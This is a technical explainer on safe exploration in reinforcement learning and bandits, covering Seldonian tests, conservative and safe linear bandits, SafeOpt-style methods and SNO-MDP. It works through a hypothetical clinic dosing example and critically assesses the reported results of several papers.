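The theory applies to Daedalus, but all the published results are for Daedalus2. Thomas and colleagues tested Daedalus2 with δ = 0.05 on a 4-by-4 gridworld, mountain car, and an ad-selection simulator built from a Fortune 20 company's data.

| Problem | Histories per round | Runs | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Mountain car | 50 | 100 | Below 0.6% |
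| Digital marketing | 50 to 500 | 10 | 0 |

The BCa bootstrap improved the policy fastest, in some cases after only 50 histories, followed by the t bound and then the exact bound. Repeating the test also made better use of the data. With 200 histories of mountain car and an approximate bound, the batch algorithm reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to collecting data from progressively better policies, since those data are more informative about even better ones.

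The low error rates are weaker evidence than they look. Ten runs without an error are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% per run. The mountain car error rate, just below 0.6%, cannot be a share of the 100 runs, because one bad run would be 1%. If it is a share of individual tests, each run of 900 histories contains 18 tests, and 100 runs contain 1,800. The rate would then mean about ten errors, which could have affected as many as 10% of the runs. The fixed floor probably also kept the error rates low, since later candidates could be worse than the current policy and still be well above the first policy.

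### Count the errors over all the rounds

Each test in Daedalus has at most a probability δ of approving an unsafe policy, but these probabilities add up. Suppose the clinic runs ten independent tests of unsafe policies, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The 2015 paper gives the bound on this chance over k rounds as min{1, 2δ}, which would be 10% here. This must be a misprint, because it does not depend on k and is correct only for one or two rounds. Thomas gives the correct bound in his dissertation, min{1, kδ}, which is 50% for ten rounds. This is the union bound, which holds even when the tests are not independent. At δ = 0.05, it reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

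The actual risk is lower when some candidates are safe, because approving a safe policy is never an error. But the clinic does not know which candidates are safe, so it has to plan for the worst case.

### Divide δ among the rounds

The clinic can control the total risk by choosing one δ for the whole programme and giving each round a share. If it knows that there will be ten rounds, it can test each at δ/10. If it doesn't know when it will stop, it can give round k the share

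δₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1 however long the programme lasts. The clinic then repeats this procedure:

1. Before the first round, fix δ, the tolerance and the original policy as the baseline.
2. Collect records under the current policy and divide them into candidate data and safety data.
3. Choose a candidate without using the safety data, and test it at δₖ.
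4. If it passes, deploy it and collect fresh safety data for the next round. The old safety data can join the candidate data, because no later test will use them.
5. If it fails, keep the safety data, add new records and test another candidate at the next level. The result of the failed test must not influence the choice of the new candidate.

The table uses a total δ of 0.05. The last column shows how many records "always B" would need in each round if the clinic were already giving B to half its patients and used the best fixed bet.

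| Round | δₖ | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 800 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 1,190 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 1,390 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 1,670 |

The tenth round has 1/55 of the first round's share but needs only about twice as many records, because the number of records required grows with the logarithm of 1/δₖ. With ten equal shares, every round would need about 1,150 records.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a schedule that shrinks more slowly, in which round r gets δ / (2.11(r + 1) ln²(r + 1)). Most of the early rounds get less, but round 100 gets about twice as much. This schedule suits a controller that starts new tests at regular intervals to keep its certificates current.

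Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid lowering the test's level each time a candidate passes. Their method, Dejavu, trains candidates in a simulator and tests them on data from the policy already running in the real environment. When a candidate passes, the next test reuses the same share of δ. This is possible because the guarantee concerns whether *any* unsafe policy is ever deployed. If the candidate was safe, the test made no error, so its share of δ is still available. If the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors do not count as further failures.

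Dejavu also reserves part of δ for retries after a failure and fixes their test levels before collecting the data. After nine passes in a row, the tenth test gets about 56% of the total δ, compared with 0.9% under the simple schedule. The clinic cannot simply add this rule to the procedure above, because reusing safety data after a failure requires Dejavu's stricter accounting.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, a navigation task with hazards and a small icy grid. Each test had 20 runs and an overall error limit of 10%, including 2.5 percentage points for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. Dejavu stayed within the error limit on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A repeated version of the 2015 algorithm was also safe but barely changed its policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly in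 the real environment, earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit.

Twenty runs are too few to check a 10% limit closely. The comparison with the 2015 algorithm also doesn't isolate the effect of the test, because Dejavu got its candidates from a simulator while the older method used a fifth of its real data to find them. Dejavu caps the importance weights, which can hide harm, so its guarantee also requires that no weight would exceed the cap. An average capped weight below 1 is a sign that some weights would exceed it.

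### Reuse safety data without losing the guarantee

Fresh safety data are hard to collect, so it would help to reuse the old data after a deployment. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) studies such reuse for prediction algorithms that developers update repeatedly. Its method limits what the developer learns from each test. If the developer sees only "pass" or "fail", each test can lead to only two possible next candidates, so all the possible candidates form a tree. The guarantee holds if the error level covers the whole tree, including candidates that are never tested.

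The simplest correction divides δ equally among all these candidates. Five rounds have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 candidates, so each test would run at δ/31 instead of δ/5. At δ = 0.05, a betting test needs about 40% more data at δ/31 than at δ/5, but the clinic can keep all its safety data. Daedalus2 could not use this correction unchanged, because it also uses the safety data to rank the approved policies.

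Another solution is to choose the candidate before collecting any data. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) derives bounds that remain valid when the policy collecting the data changes in response to earlier results. The clinic could therefore start testing "always B" on the first day and continue the test through every change of policy, weighting each record based on the policy in use at the time. It could also test other candidates this way, as long as it listed them in advance and divided δ among the tests.

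### Check the result at any time

The clinic may also want to check the same candidate several times as records arrive. With an ordinary confidence bound, repeated checks raise the error rate. The bound holds at a sample size fixed in advance, but if the clinic stops at the first pass, the sample size depends on the data. If it keeps checking forever, the t test is certain to eventually approve a policy that is exactly on the safety limit.

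The betting test from earlier gives an anytime-valid bound, which holds at every sample size at once. If a policy is unsafe, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The clinic can therefore check the stake after every patient and deploy the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 1/δₖ.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, call this "gated deployment". The user collects data with the current policy and switches to the new one once a lower bound on the improvement rises above zero. If the upper bound falls below zero, the user discards the new policy.

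One experiment applied this to images of handwritten digits, where a policy chose one of ten labels and earned a reward if it was right. The new policy was right about 17 percentage points more often than the current one. At 99% confidence, the gated test approved it after an average of 657 logged decisions over five runs. An ordinary A/B test, which runs both policies side by side, needed 440 decisions, half of them made by the new policy. If the new policy had been worse, the A/B test would have exposed 220 cases to it, while the gated test would not have deployed it.

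The gated test still had a drawback. It relied on data from a policy that chose a label at random a tenth of the time, or in about 66 of the 657 decisions. Without some randomness, the logged data might have contained no information about the labels that only the new policy would choose.

### When the old policy never tries an action

Repeating the test cannot show that an action is safe if no approved policy takes that action. Suppose the clinic wants to try treatment C, which none of its patients has received. It needs records of C to show that C is safe, but it will not give C to patients until it has shown this. More records of A and B would not show whether C is safe.

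*Conformal Policy Control* cannot resolve this deadlock, because its cap is a multiple of the old policy's probability, which is zero for C. Dejavu can use a simulator to find a policy that uses C, but the safety test still needs real records of C.

A clinic that succeeds can also create the deadlock, because once it gives everyone B, it stops learning about A. Thomas warns that data from a nearly deterministic policy may provide little information if conditions later change, and suggests keeping some randomness in the policy.

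The clinic can gather evidence about C through a randomised trial small enough to keep any rise in the bleeding rate within the tolerance. Suppose it gives C to a randomly chosen share of patients and treats the rest under the old policy. Even if C caused bleeding in everyone who took it, the overall rate could rise by no more than that share. With a tolerance of 0.005, the clinic can therefore give C to 1 patient in 200 without any evidence about C. As evidence arrives, it can increase the share to the tolerance divided by an upper bound on C's bleeding rate.

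The table shows one possible course of the trial. It uses exact bounds at the first two levels of the schedule, 0.025 and 0.0083, and the clinic decides in advance to check after 20 and 100 patients on C.

| Patients on C so far | Bleeds on C | Upper bound on C's bleeding rate | Largest share who can get C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0 | 16.8% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 2 | 8.4% | 6.0% |

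The clinic would treat about 4,000 patients before 20 had received C, and about 2,700 more before another 80 had. With a tolerance of zero, the trial could start only if the clinic already knew that C was no more harmful than the old policy.

The constraint limits average harm and does little to protect the people in the trial. All of the first 20 patients on C could bleed without violating the constraint. The clinic would need patients' consent and good reason to think C is reasonably safe before giving it to anyone.

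Outside data can provide that reason and speed up the trial. If none of 300 patients in a published study bled on C, the exact 95% upper bound on C's bleeding rate is about 1%. But this bound applies to the clinic only if its patients and use of the drug are similar to the study's.

The clinic could also rely on an assumption about how treatments are related. If C is a lower dose of B, and a lower dose never causes more bleeding, then any upper bound on B's bleeding rate also applies to C. The clinic cannot test that assumption with the records of A and B, so if it is wrong, the clinic will find out only by giving patients C.

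## Explore under a constraint in bandits

The trial of treatment C limited harm by capping how many patients could get the drug. Several bandit algorithms apply this kind of limit again for each patient. RobinHood learns only from logged data, but these algorithms choose each action themselves and start acting before any policy has passed a test.

Papers on these algorithms measure the cost of learning by regret, the average reward lost by not choosing the best action every time:

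regret after T patients = T × best action's average reward − sum of the chosen actions' average rewards

An algorithm that never learns has regret proportional to T, the number of patients. If regret grows with √T, four times as many patients only double the total regret, so the average regret per patient shrinks towards zero. A constraint slows exploration, and the extra regret measures the reward lost to that delay. When a constraint permanently rules out some actions, regret is measured against the best *safe* action, so it doesn't include the reward lost by ruling out better but unsafe actions.

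### Spend a budget of reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new designs for its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind what the current design would have earned. Their constraint must hold after every round t:

sum of the chosen actions' average rewards ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Here μ₀ is the average reward of the old policy and α is the fraction of it that the user will risk. "Safe" therefore describes only the total reward so far, not any single round or any harm that the reward leaves out.

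The left side minus the right side is the budget. Each round under the old policy adds αμ₀ to it, and a poor action reduces it. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which tries whichever action could plausibly be the best:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each action's average reward.
2. Propose the action with the highest upper bound.
3. Work out what the budget would be after taking it, counting every trial of a new action at that action's current lower bound.
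4. Take the proposed action if the budget would be at least zero. Otherwise, follow the old policy.

Suppose the clinic scores pain relief from 0 to 1 and knows that its old policy averages 0.5. With α = 0.1, it must keep an average of at least 0.45. Treatment C's true average is 0.6, but nobody has received it, so its lower bound is 0.

| Patient | Relief counted so far | Relief required | Budget if this patient gets C | Choice |
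|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | Old policy |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.40 | Old policy |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.05 | −0.05 | Old policy |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.50 | 0 | C |
| 11 | 4.5 | 4.95 | −0.45 | Old policy |
| 20 | 9.0 | 9.00 | 0 | C |

One result isn't enough to raise C's lower bound above zero, so the algorithm still counts the tenth patient as having had no relief. It gives C to one patient in ten until the bound rises above zero. With the paper's simplest confidence interval, scaled to outcomes between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05 and an observed average of 0.6, that takes 16 patients on C, or about 160 in all. Each further trial then uses up less of the budget. After about 290 patients on the old policy, the constraint no longer limits the use of C and everyone can get it. Those 290 patients each lost an average of 0.1 units of relief to caution, or about 29 units in total.

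Wu and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of the order

√(KTL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where K is the number of new actions and L grows with the logarithm of T. Ordinary UCB already has the first term, so the second is the price of the constraint. Halving α doubles it. The bound shows how the price scales but is far too loose to predict it. For the clinic's example, the full formula gives about 1,800 over 10,000 patients, although never trying C would cost only 1,000.

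A simpler algorithm, BudgetFirst, stays with the old policy until the budget can cover UCB's worst possible losses. It multiplies the main regret term by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here, instead of adding to it. Wu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, every algorithm that meets the constraint incurs extra regret of order K/(αμ₀), even if only the final total has to meet it. In their simulations with α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to ordinary UCB's. An algorithm that had to meet the constraint only at the end did better, because it could explore heavily at the start.

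*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the budget rule to actions described by numerical features, such as a patient's age combined with a dose. It assumes that average reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights, so a result for one action also gives information about others. The algorithm keeps the set of weights that are plausible given the data, and takes a new action only if doing so would stay within the budget even under the worst of those weights. The extra regret does not grow with T, because the algorithm falls back on the old policy only a limited number of times. This extra regret is larger when α is small and smaller when the old policy is already nearly optimal.

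The simulation had 100 actions with four features each and used the tenth-best action as the old policy. The results are averages over 1,000 runs. The standard linear algorithm broke the constraint in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small, while the conservative algorithm never broke it in those rounds.

The budget rule has a weakness when single outcomes matter. After 9,000 patients on the old policy, the clinic would have saved 450 units of relief, and could then give the next 1,000 patients a treatment that does nothing without violating the constraint. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires the action in every round to earn at least 1 − α of the old policy's reward. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) keeps the running total but applies the limit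 to the rewards received, not to their averages.

The clinic could also use the budget to limit bleeding by scoring 1 for each patient who doesn't bleed. The old policy then averages 0.953. With a tolerance of 0.005, the clinic could give C to one patient after every 190 on the old policy, which is close to the 1 in 200 it calculated for its trial.

### Keep every action within a limit

In a safe linear bandit, every action must meet the constraint from the first round, and savings from earlier rounds don't count. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, write the constraint as

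μᵀBx ≤ c

where x is a list of numbers describing the action, such as the doses of several drugs. The user knows the matrix B and the limit c but not the weights μ. The user must also know a number S that the length of μ cannot exceed, and taking no action (x = 0) must be safe.

These assumptions give the algorithm a starting point. Suppose the largest available dose of a drug, written as 1, lowers blood pressure by 20 points on average, smaller doses lower it proportionally, and the clinic will accept an average fall of at most 10 points. The largest safe dose is then 0.5. The clinic doesn't know this, but it is sure that a full dose lowers pressure by no more than 100 points, so it can safely start at 10/100 = 0.1. With several drugs, the initial safe set contains every x for which the length of Bx is at most c/S.

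The set then expands as data arrive. At each round, the algorithm works out which values of μ are plausible and allows only the actions that would be safe under all of them. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, assume that the user also measures the side effect after each action, with some noise. For a single drug, their rule becomes

largest allowed dose = limit / (estimated effect of a full dose + β / √V)

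where V is a small constant plus the sum of all the squared doses so far, and β grows very slowly with the number of patients. The table applies this to the clinic's invented numbers, with a noise of 5 points and 95% confidence. It assumes that the estimated effect is correct and that the clinic relies on its starting dose until the data allow a higher one.

| Patients so far | Allowed dose if all of them got 0.1 | Allowed dose if each got the largest dose allowed |
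|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

After ten patients, the allowed dose has hardly changed, although a dose nearly five times as high would be safe. A dose of 0.1 lowers pressure by only 2 points on average, which is small compared with the noise. The information from each patient grows with the square of the dose, so a patient on 0.1 provides 1/25 as much information as a patient on 0.5. Because the limit keeps doses low, the trial produces little of the evidence needed to relax it.

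The earlier trial of C followed the same kind of rule, applied to the share of patients on C instead of the dose. In that trial, linearity held without being assumed, because doubling the share of patients on C always doubles C's contribution to the average harm.

### What the limit adds to regret

Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, first picks actions at random from the initial safe set. It then recomputes the allowed set every round and takes the allowed action with the highest plausible reward. Its regret depends on the safety gap, which is how far the harm of the best safe action falls below the limit.

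If the gap is positive and the user knows its size, the random phase can be short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of T. Halving the gap roughly quadruples that length. The best action is then inside the allowed set for the whole second phase, and regret grows with √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, as it would without a constraint.

If the gap is zero, the proven bound does worsen to T^(2/3). The best action lies exactly on the limit, so no finite amount of data can guarantee that the allowed set will contain it. Suppose the random phase lasts T′ rounds. It costs an amount proportional to T′ and leaves an uncertainty proportional to 1/√T′, which the algorithm then pays for in each later round. The total is roughly

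T′ + T / √T′

which is smallest when T′ is proportional to T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a million patients would cost 1,000 at the √T rate and 10,000 at the T^(2/3) rate.

The same worst-case bound applies when the gap is positive but the user doesn't know its size. Amani and colleagues offer a variant that estimates the gap and ends the random phase early if possible. In a simulation with a positive gap, this variant performed almost as well as the version given the gap, but they give no separate proof for it.

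A zero gap is fairly common. For example, if higher doses relieve more pain, the best safe dose is always the one at the limit, so the gap is zero. An unfavourable bound therefore applies in many problems where the constraint determines the outcome.

Moradipari and colleagues recover the √T rate for any gap, without a random phase. The last column of the table shows why this is possible for one drug. Each patient gets the largest dose allowed, which is also the most informative about higher doses. The total shortfall from the ideal dose of 0.5 is about 38 full doses after 200 patients and 87 after 1,000. With five times as many patients, the shortfall is about 2.3 times as large, close to the square root of five.

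With several drugs, the algorithm also has to explore in the right direction. The Safe-LTS algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random set of plausible reward weights each round and takes the action that would be best if they were correct. Because the allowed set may not contain the best action, the draws have to be wider than usual to compensate. The proof widens them by a factor of 1 + 2LS/C, where L is the largest possible action and C is the limit. With the clinic's numbers, this factor is 21. Regret still grows at the same rate as without a constraint, but the constant can be much larger.

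This result does not quite settle whether any algorithm could beat T^(2/3) when the gap is zero in the setting where Amani and colleagues left that question open, because Safe-LTS uses a noisy measurement of the harm after every action, whereas Safe-LUCB has to estimate the harm from the reward. The extra information is a reason for a clinic to measure the side effect if it can.

### Limit the harm each patient experiences

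A limit on average harm still allows many patients to exceed that limit. At the "safe" dose of 0.5, blood pressure drops by 10 points on average, so if the noise is symmetrical, it drops by more than 10 points in about half of the patients.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the realised cost instead, meaning the harm that actually occurs. At every round, the probability that the cost stays within the limit must be at least 1 − δ. Their model has a single adjustable dose, and the noise grows with the dose, as it might if strong treatment made patients' responses less predictable. When the effect is proportional to the dose, a dose is safe if

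dose × ( average effect + κ √(2 ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ limit

where the average effect is for a full dose and κ measures the noise at that dose. It can depend on the patient's features, so a patient with poor kidneys may get a lower limit.

Suppose the clinic's noise is 10 points at a full dose and δ is 0.05. Even if the clinic knew the drug's effect exactly, the largest allowed dose would fall from 0.5 to 0.22. The dose is this low partly because the formula has to cover any noise distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the noise is normal, about 0.7% of patients at that dose will exceed the limit, rather than the 5% that δ allows. To be 95% sure that none of 1,000 patients exceeds it, the clinic could set δ to 0.00005, which would lower the dose only to about 0.16.

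The algorithm starts from the same kind of worst-case bound as Safe-LUCB, plus the allowance for noise, so the clinic's first dose would be 0.08. It then chooses doses by assuming the highest plausible reward and the greatest plausible harm. Its regret grows with √T, but is measured against a policy that knows all the averages and obeys the same limit, so it doesn't include the pain relief that patients lose when the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.22.

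In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. A method that limited only the average exceeded the same limit in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the limit's value. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other method wasn't meant to limit individual outcomes. They also tested regret on NASA data about ageing batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the harm. They had no true values to compare against, so they fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as the truth. That experiment can't show what happens when the linear model is wrong. They leave tests on clinical data to future work.

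### Abstain when one mistake could cost too much

All of these methods assume that the average loss from a single action is bounded. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) drops that assumption. In each round, an algorithm sees a situation and either commits, by following a policy trained earlier, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and gives the algorithm no information. Committing earns at most 1 on average but can lose any amount.

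The trained policy works well in one familiar situation, and we assume its average reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation. This smoothness assumption lets the algorithm bound how low the average reward could be in an unfamiliar situation. For example, a dosing program might work well for a typical 50-year-old but become less predictable the more a patient differs from that person.

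They prove that some caution is necessary. If situations can be so unusual that their average distance is infinite, an algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret for some reward functions. Standard bandit algorithms do this, since they start by trying every action.

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, the number of rounds, when every situation lies at distance T. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose about LT on the first try, and only committing reveals which. Abstaining throughout avoids that loss but could forgo a total reward of T.

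Their algorithm abstains whenever the distance exceeds ln T, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 rounds. It divides the trusted region inside that distance into small cubes and keeps committing in each cube until the data show that committing there does harm. With n features, the regret grows roughly as

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × (share of situations beyond ln T)

ignoring logarithms. One feature gives T^(2/3) for the first term, but ten give T^(11/12), which is barely better than not learning at all. The second term is the reward lost by abstaining in unfamiliar cases.

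"Safe" here means that no single mistake is very large compared with the whole run. The trusted region grows with T, so an algorithm set to treat more patients will take larger risks with each one, because later gains can make up for them. A patient who suffers serious harm gets nothing from those gains. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this limitation, noting that a long enough run can make up for any given error in their model.

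### Compare these methods with a Seldonian test

The table sets out what each method limits and what it relies on.

| Method | What it limits | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative bandit | Shortfall in total average reward so far | An old policy with a positive reward, and bounded noise |
| Safe linear bandit | Average harm of every action | Linear harm, a bound on its size, and a known safe action |
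| Realised-cost limit | Chance that a patient's harm exceeds the limit | A known dose–response curve, bounded noise and effect, and a dose of zero being harmless |
| Abstention | Size of the average loss from one action | Smooth rewards, a familiar situation where the policy works, and harmless abstention |
| Seldonian test | Chance of returning a policy with too much average harm | Records with known action probabilities, and a stable environment |

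When a bandit method uses confidence sets, they hold for all rounds simultaneously, so a single error allowance δ covers the estimates for the whole run. The clinic doesn't have to divide δ among successive tests, as it did when it repeated the Seldonian test.

The methods also respond differently to missing evidence. A safe linear bandit, like a Seldonian test, rejects any option without enough evidence that it is safe. The abstention algorithm acts within its trusted region until there is evidence of harm. A clinic that confused the two could expose patients to a harmful treatment because it had not yet recorded enough injuries to detect the harm.

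Assuming a linear effect lets an algorithm judge doses that nobody has tried, but it can also make the algorithm confidently wrong. Suppose the fall in blood pressure is actually 40 times the *square* of the dose. The largest safe dose is still 0.5, but the average fall at 0.1 is only 0.4 points, so a straight line predicts a fall of 4 at a full dose. After 1,000 patients on 0.1, the earlier formula would allow a dose of 0.84, which would lower blood pressure by 28 points on average. More data at the low dose would not reveal the error. A Seldonian test based on importance sampling could not evaluate 0.84 from those records, and a correctly designed one would return NSF. The clinic can reduce the risk by raising the dose in small steps and checking at each step that the straight line still fits. Gaussian-process methods replace the straight line with a flexible smooth curve, but they still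 need an assumption about how fast the curve can change.

The clinic can also combine the approaches, using a constrained bandit to collect data and a Seldonian test to check the final policy before adopting it. This is harder with UCB methods, because the earlier records fully determine which action they choose, and importance sampling needs that choice to be random. To reuse the data, the clinic should choose at random among the allowed actions for at least some patients and record the probability of each choice.

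## Explore under a constraint when actions change the state

In full reinforcement learning, an action can be harmless when the clinic takes it and still lead to a state where no safe action remains. For example, a long-acting injection might do no harm on the first day, but if the patient's kidneys clear the drug too slowly, it builds up over the following days and the clinic can no longer prevent the harm. A safe linear bandit checks only the harm of each action, but when actions change the state, an algorithm also has to check that it can return safely from the state an action leads to.

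### Certify points close to known safe ones

Many of these algorithms build on SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015 for bandit problems. SafeOpt describes harm with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each possible dose an estimated effect and a range of uncertainty. The range is narrow near doses that patients have already received and wide far from them. A formula called the kernel sets how much a result at one dose affects the estimate and range at another.

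SafeOpt starts with doses that the user knows to be safe. It adds an untried dose if

upper bound on harm at a safe dose + L × distance between the doses ≤ limit

L is the smoothness constant, the maximum rate at which harm can change with dose. The original rule requires a safety score to stay above a threshold, which is the same rule with the signs reversed.

The drug from the previous section lowers blood pressure by 40 times the square of the dose, and the limit is 10 points. Its effect changes fastest at a full dose, at 80 points per unit of dose, so L = 80 is correct. If the clinic tests each dose on enough patients to put the upper bound 1 point above the true average, the bound at a dose of 0.1 is 1.4 points, which leaves 8.6 points to spare. The clinic can therefore raise the dose by 8.6 / 80, or about 0.11.

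| Dose tested | True average fall | Upper bound | Largest dose now certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.21 |
| 0.21 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.37 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.41 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 0.44 |

The steps shrink as the dose approaches the true limit of 0.5, and the dose can never pass 0.474, where the upper bound itself reaches 10. Halving the allowance would raise this ceiling to 0.487 but would take about four times as many patients at each dose. The straight-line method in the previous section allowed a dose of 0.84 after trying only 0.1.

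SafeOpt chooses its next test from two groups of safe doses: the expanders, whose results might certify new doses, and those that might turn out to be the best. It picks the dose with the widest range of uncertainty. It can jump to any certified dose, whatever it tested before. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that such jumps are impossible when actions change the state. The algorithm can then reach a safe state only by passing through others, so it needs safe routes into and out of that state.

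### Check the way back before moving

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same rule to problems such as a Mars rover that can move only to neighbouring squares. The user supplies a map of where each move leads and a set of safe starting squares. Nobody knows in advance how dangerous or how scientifically valuable the other squares are. The algorithm, SNO-MDP, works as follows:

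1. **Certify.** Use the smoothness rule to list the squares that must be safe.
2. **Check access.** Approve a certified square only if the rover can enter it in one move from the squares already approved, and can get back to them through certified squares.
3. **Expand.** Send the rover to the most uncertain expander by the shortest approved path, taking measurements on the way, then return to step 1.
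4. **Stop expanding** once the remaining uncertainty at the expanders is small enough.
5. **Optimise reward.** Plan a route through the approved squares, giving each the highest reward that the data still allow.

A flat ledge that the rover could drop onto but not climb off would pass step 1 and fail step 2.

Wachi and Sui prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every square the rover visits is safe. After enough moves, the rover's reward is also close to the best possible within the region that safe exploration can reach. That region excludes a flat, high-reward area surrounded by steep ground, because the rover can't reach it safely.

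Fully expanding the safe region can waste a lot of time. With an early-stopping rule, the algorithm plans a route using the lowest plausible reward for approved squares and the highest plausible reward for squares that might still prove safe. If the best route still stays within the approved squares, the algorithm stops expanding the region.

Wachi and Sui tested this on a real elevation map of Mars, divided into a 40-by-30 grid, where slopes above 25° counted as unsafe. The table gives each algorithm's reward as a share of what a rover with full knowledge would collect.

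| Algorithm | Reward | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP, which only expands the safe region | 0.34 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier method that also seeks reward | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with early stopping | 0.78 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with a more practical stopping rule | 0.81 | 0 |

The last version has the same safety guarantee but no proof that its reward is near the best possible. The experiment did not test the return check, because a rover that can move up, down, left and right can always undo its last move. The confidence intervals were also narrower than the theorem requires, so the guarantee cannot explain why the rover made no unsafe moves. By the paper's formula, the intervals extended about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate. For a single square, the true value would fall outside such an interval on the dangerous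 side about 8% of the time.

### Replace the Gaussian process with a local average

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so with twice the data an update takes about eight times as long. Murali and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ, called the bandwidth. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps running totals for each square. A new measurement changes only the totals nearby, so an update takes the same time regardless of how much data there is.

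The true value lies within this distance of the estimate, with high probability:

Lλ + noise term

The noise term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of nearby measurements. The residual bias, Lλ, stays fixed because the average includes squares up to λ away, where the true value may differ by as much as Lλ. With the settings from the paper's 20-by-20 grid, the two terms add up to 0.142 after 10 nearby measurements, 0.100 after 100 and 0.086 after 1,000, and the total can never fall below the bias of 0.08.

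The bias acts as a permanent safety margin. If the clinic averaged results from doses within 0.05 of each other, with L = 80, the bias would be 4 points, and the clinic could never certify a dose above about 0.39, however many patients it treated. A bandwidth of 0.01 would raise that limit to about 0.48, but each estimate would use about a fifth as many patients.

The bias also weakens the guarantee on reward. With the paper's settings, the theorem's tightest possible bound on the loss is just over 16, out of a maximum total reward of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

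On a 40-by-40 map of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29° were unsafe, the new algorithm finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds. The new algorithm made no unsafe moves and SNO-MDP made one. The new algorithm's final policy had a mean reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP's.

Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP certified 674. This comparison must contain an error, or count something other than squares, because the map has only 1,600 squares and about a sixth of them are unsafe. The difference in computing time is more convincing because it follows from how the two estimators work. The new method saves computing time but takes more steps to expand the safe region, which is a poor trade for a clinic, where patients are scarcer than computing time.

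### Test each policy against every plausible model

SNO-MDP requires knowledge of where every action leads. A clinic usually knows which outcomes are harmful but not how a dose will change a patient's condition. Model-based methods learn these changes from data, keep a set of plausible models, and limit a policy's expected total harm over an episode, such as a hospital stay. This limit accounts for states from which patients can't recover, because a policy that leads to them will have high expected harm later in the stay. Like a Seldonian constraint, though, it still allows individual episodes to go badly.

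As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, start with a set of policies known to be safe. The algorithm, ActSafe, adds a new policy if some policy already in the set satisfies

highest expected harm under any plausible model + distance to the new policy ≤ limit

This is SafeOpt's rule applied to policies instead of doses. The distance measures how much extra harm the change in policy could cause, given the smoothness of the harm and of the patient's responses. ActSafe first ignores reward and runs the safe policies whose predicted outcomes are most uncertain. It then maximises reward within the expanded set of safe policies.

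The proof covers the safety of every episode and the reward of the final policy. It assumes normally distributed noise, smooth dynamics and a known bound on how complicated the dynamics can be. The number of episodes it requires grows with at least the sixth power of episode length so, all else equal, 20-day stays would need at least 64 times as many episodes as 10-day stays.

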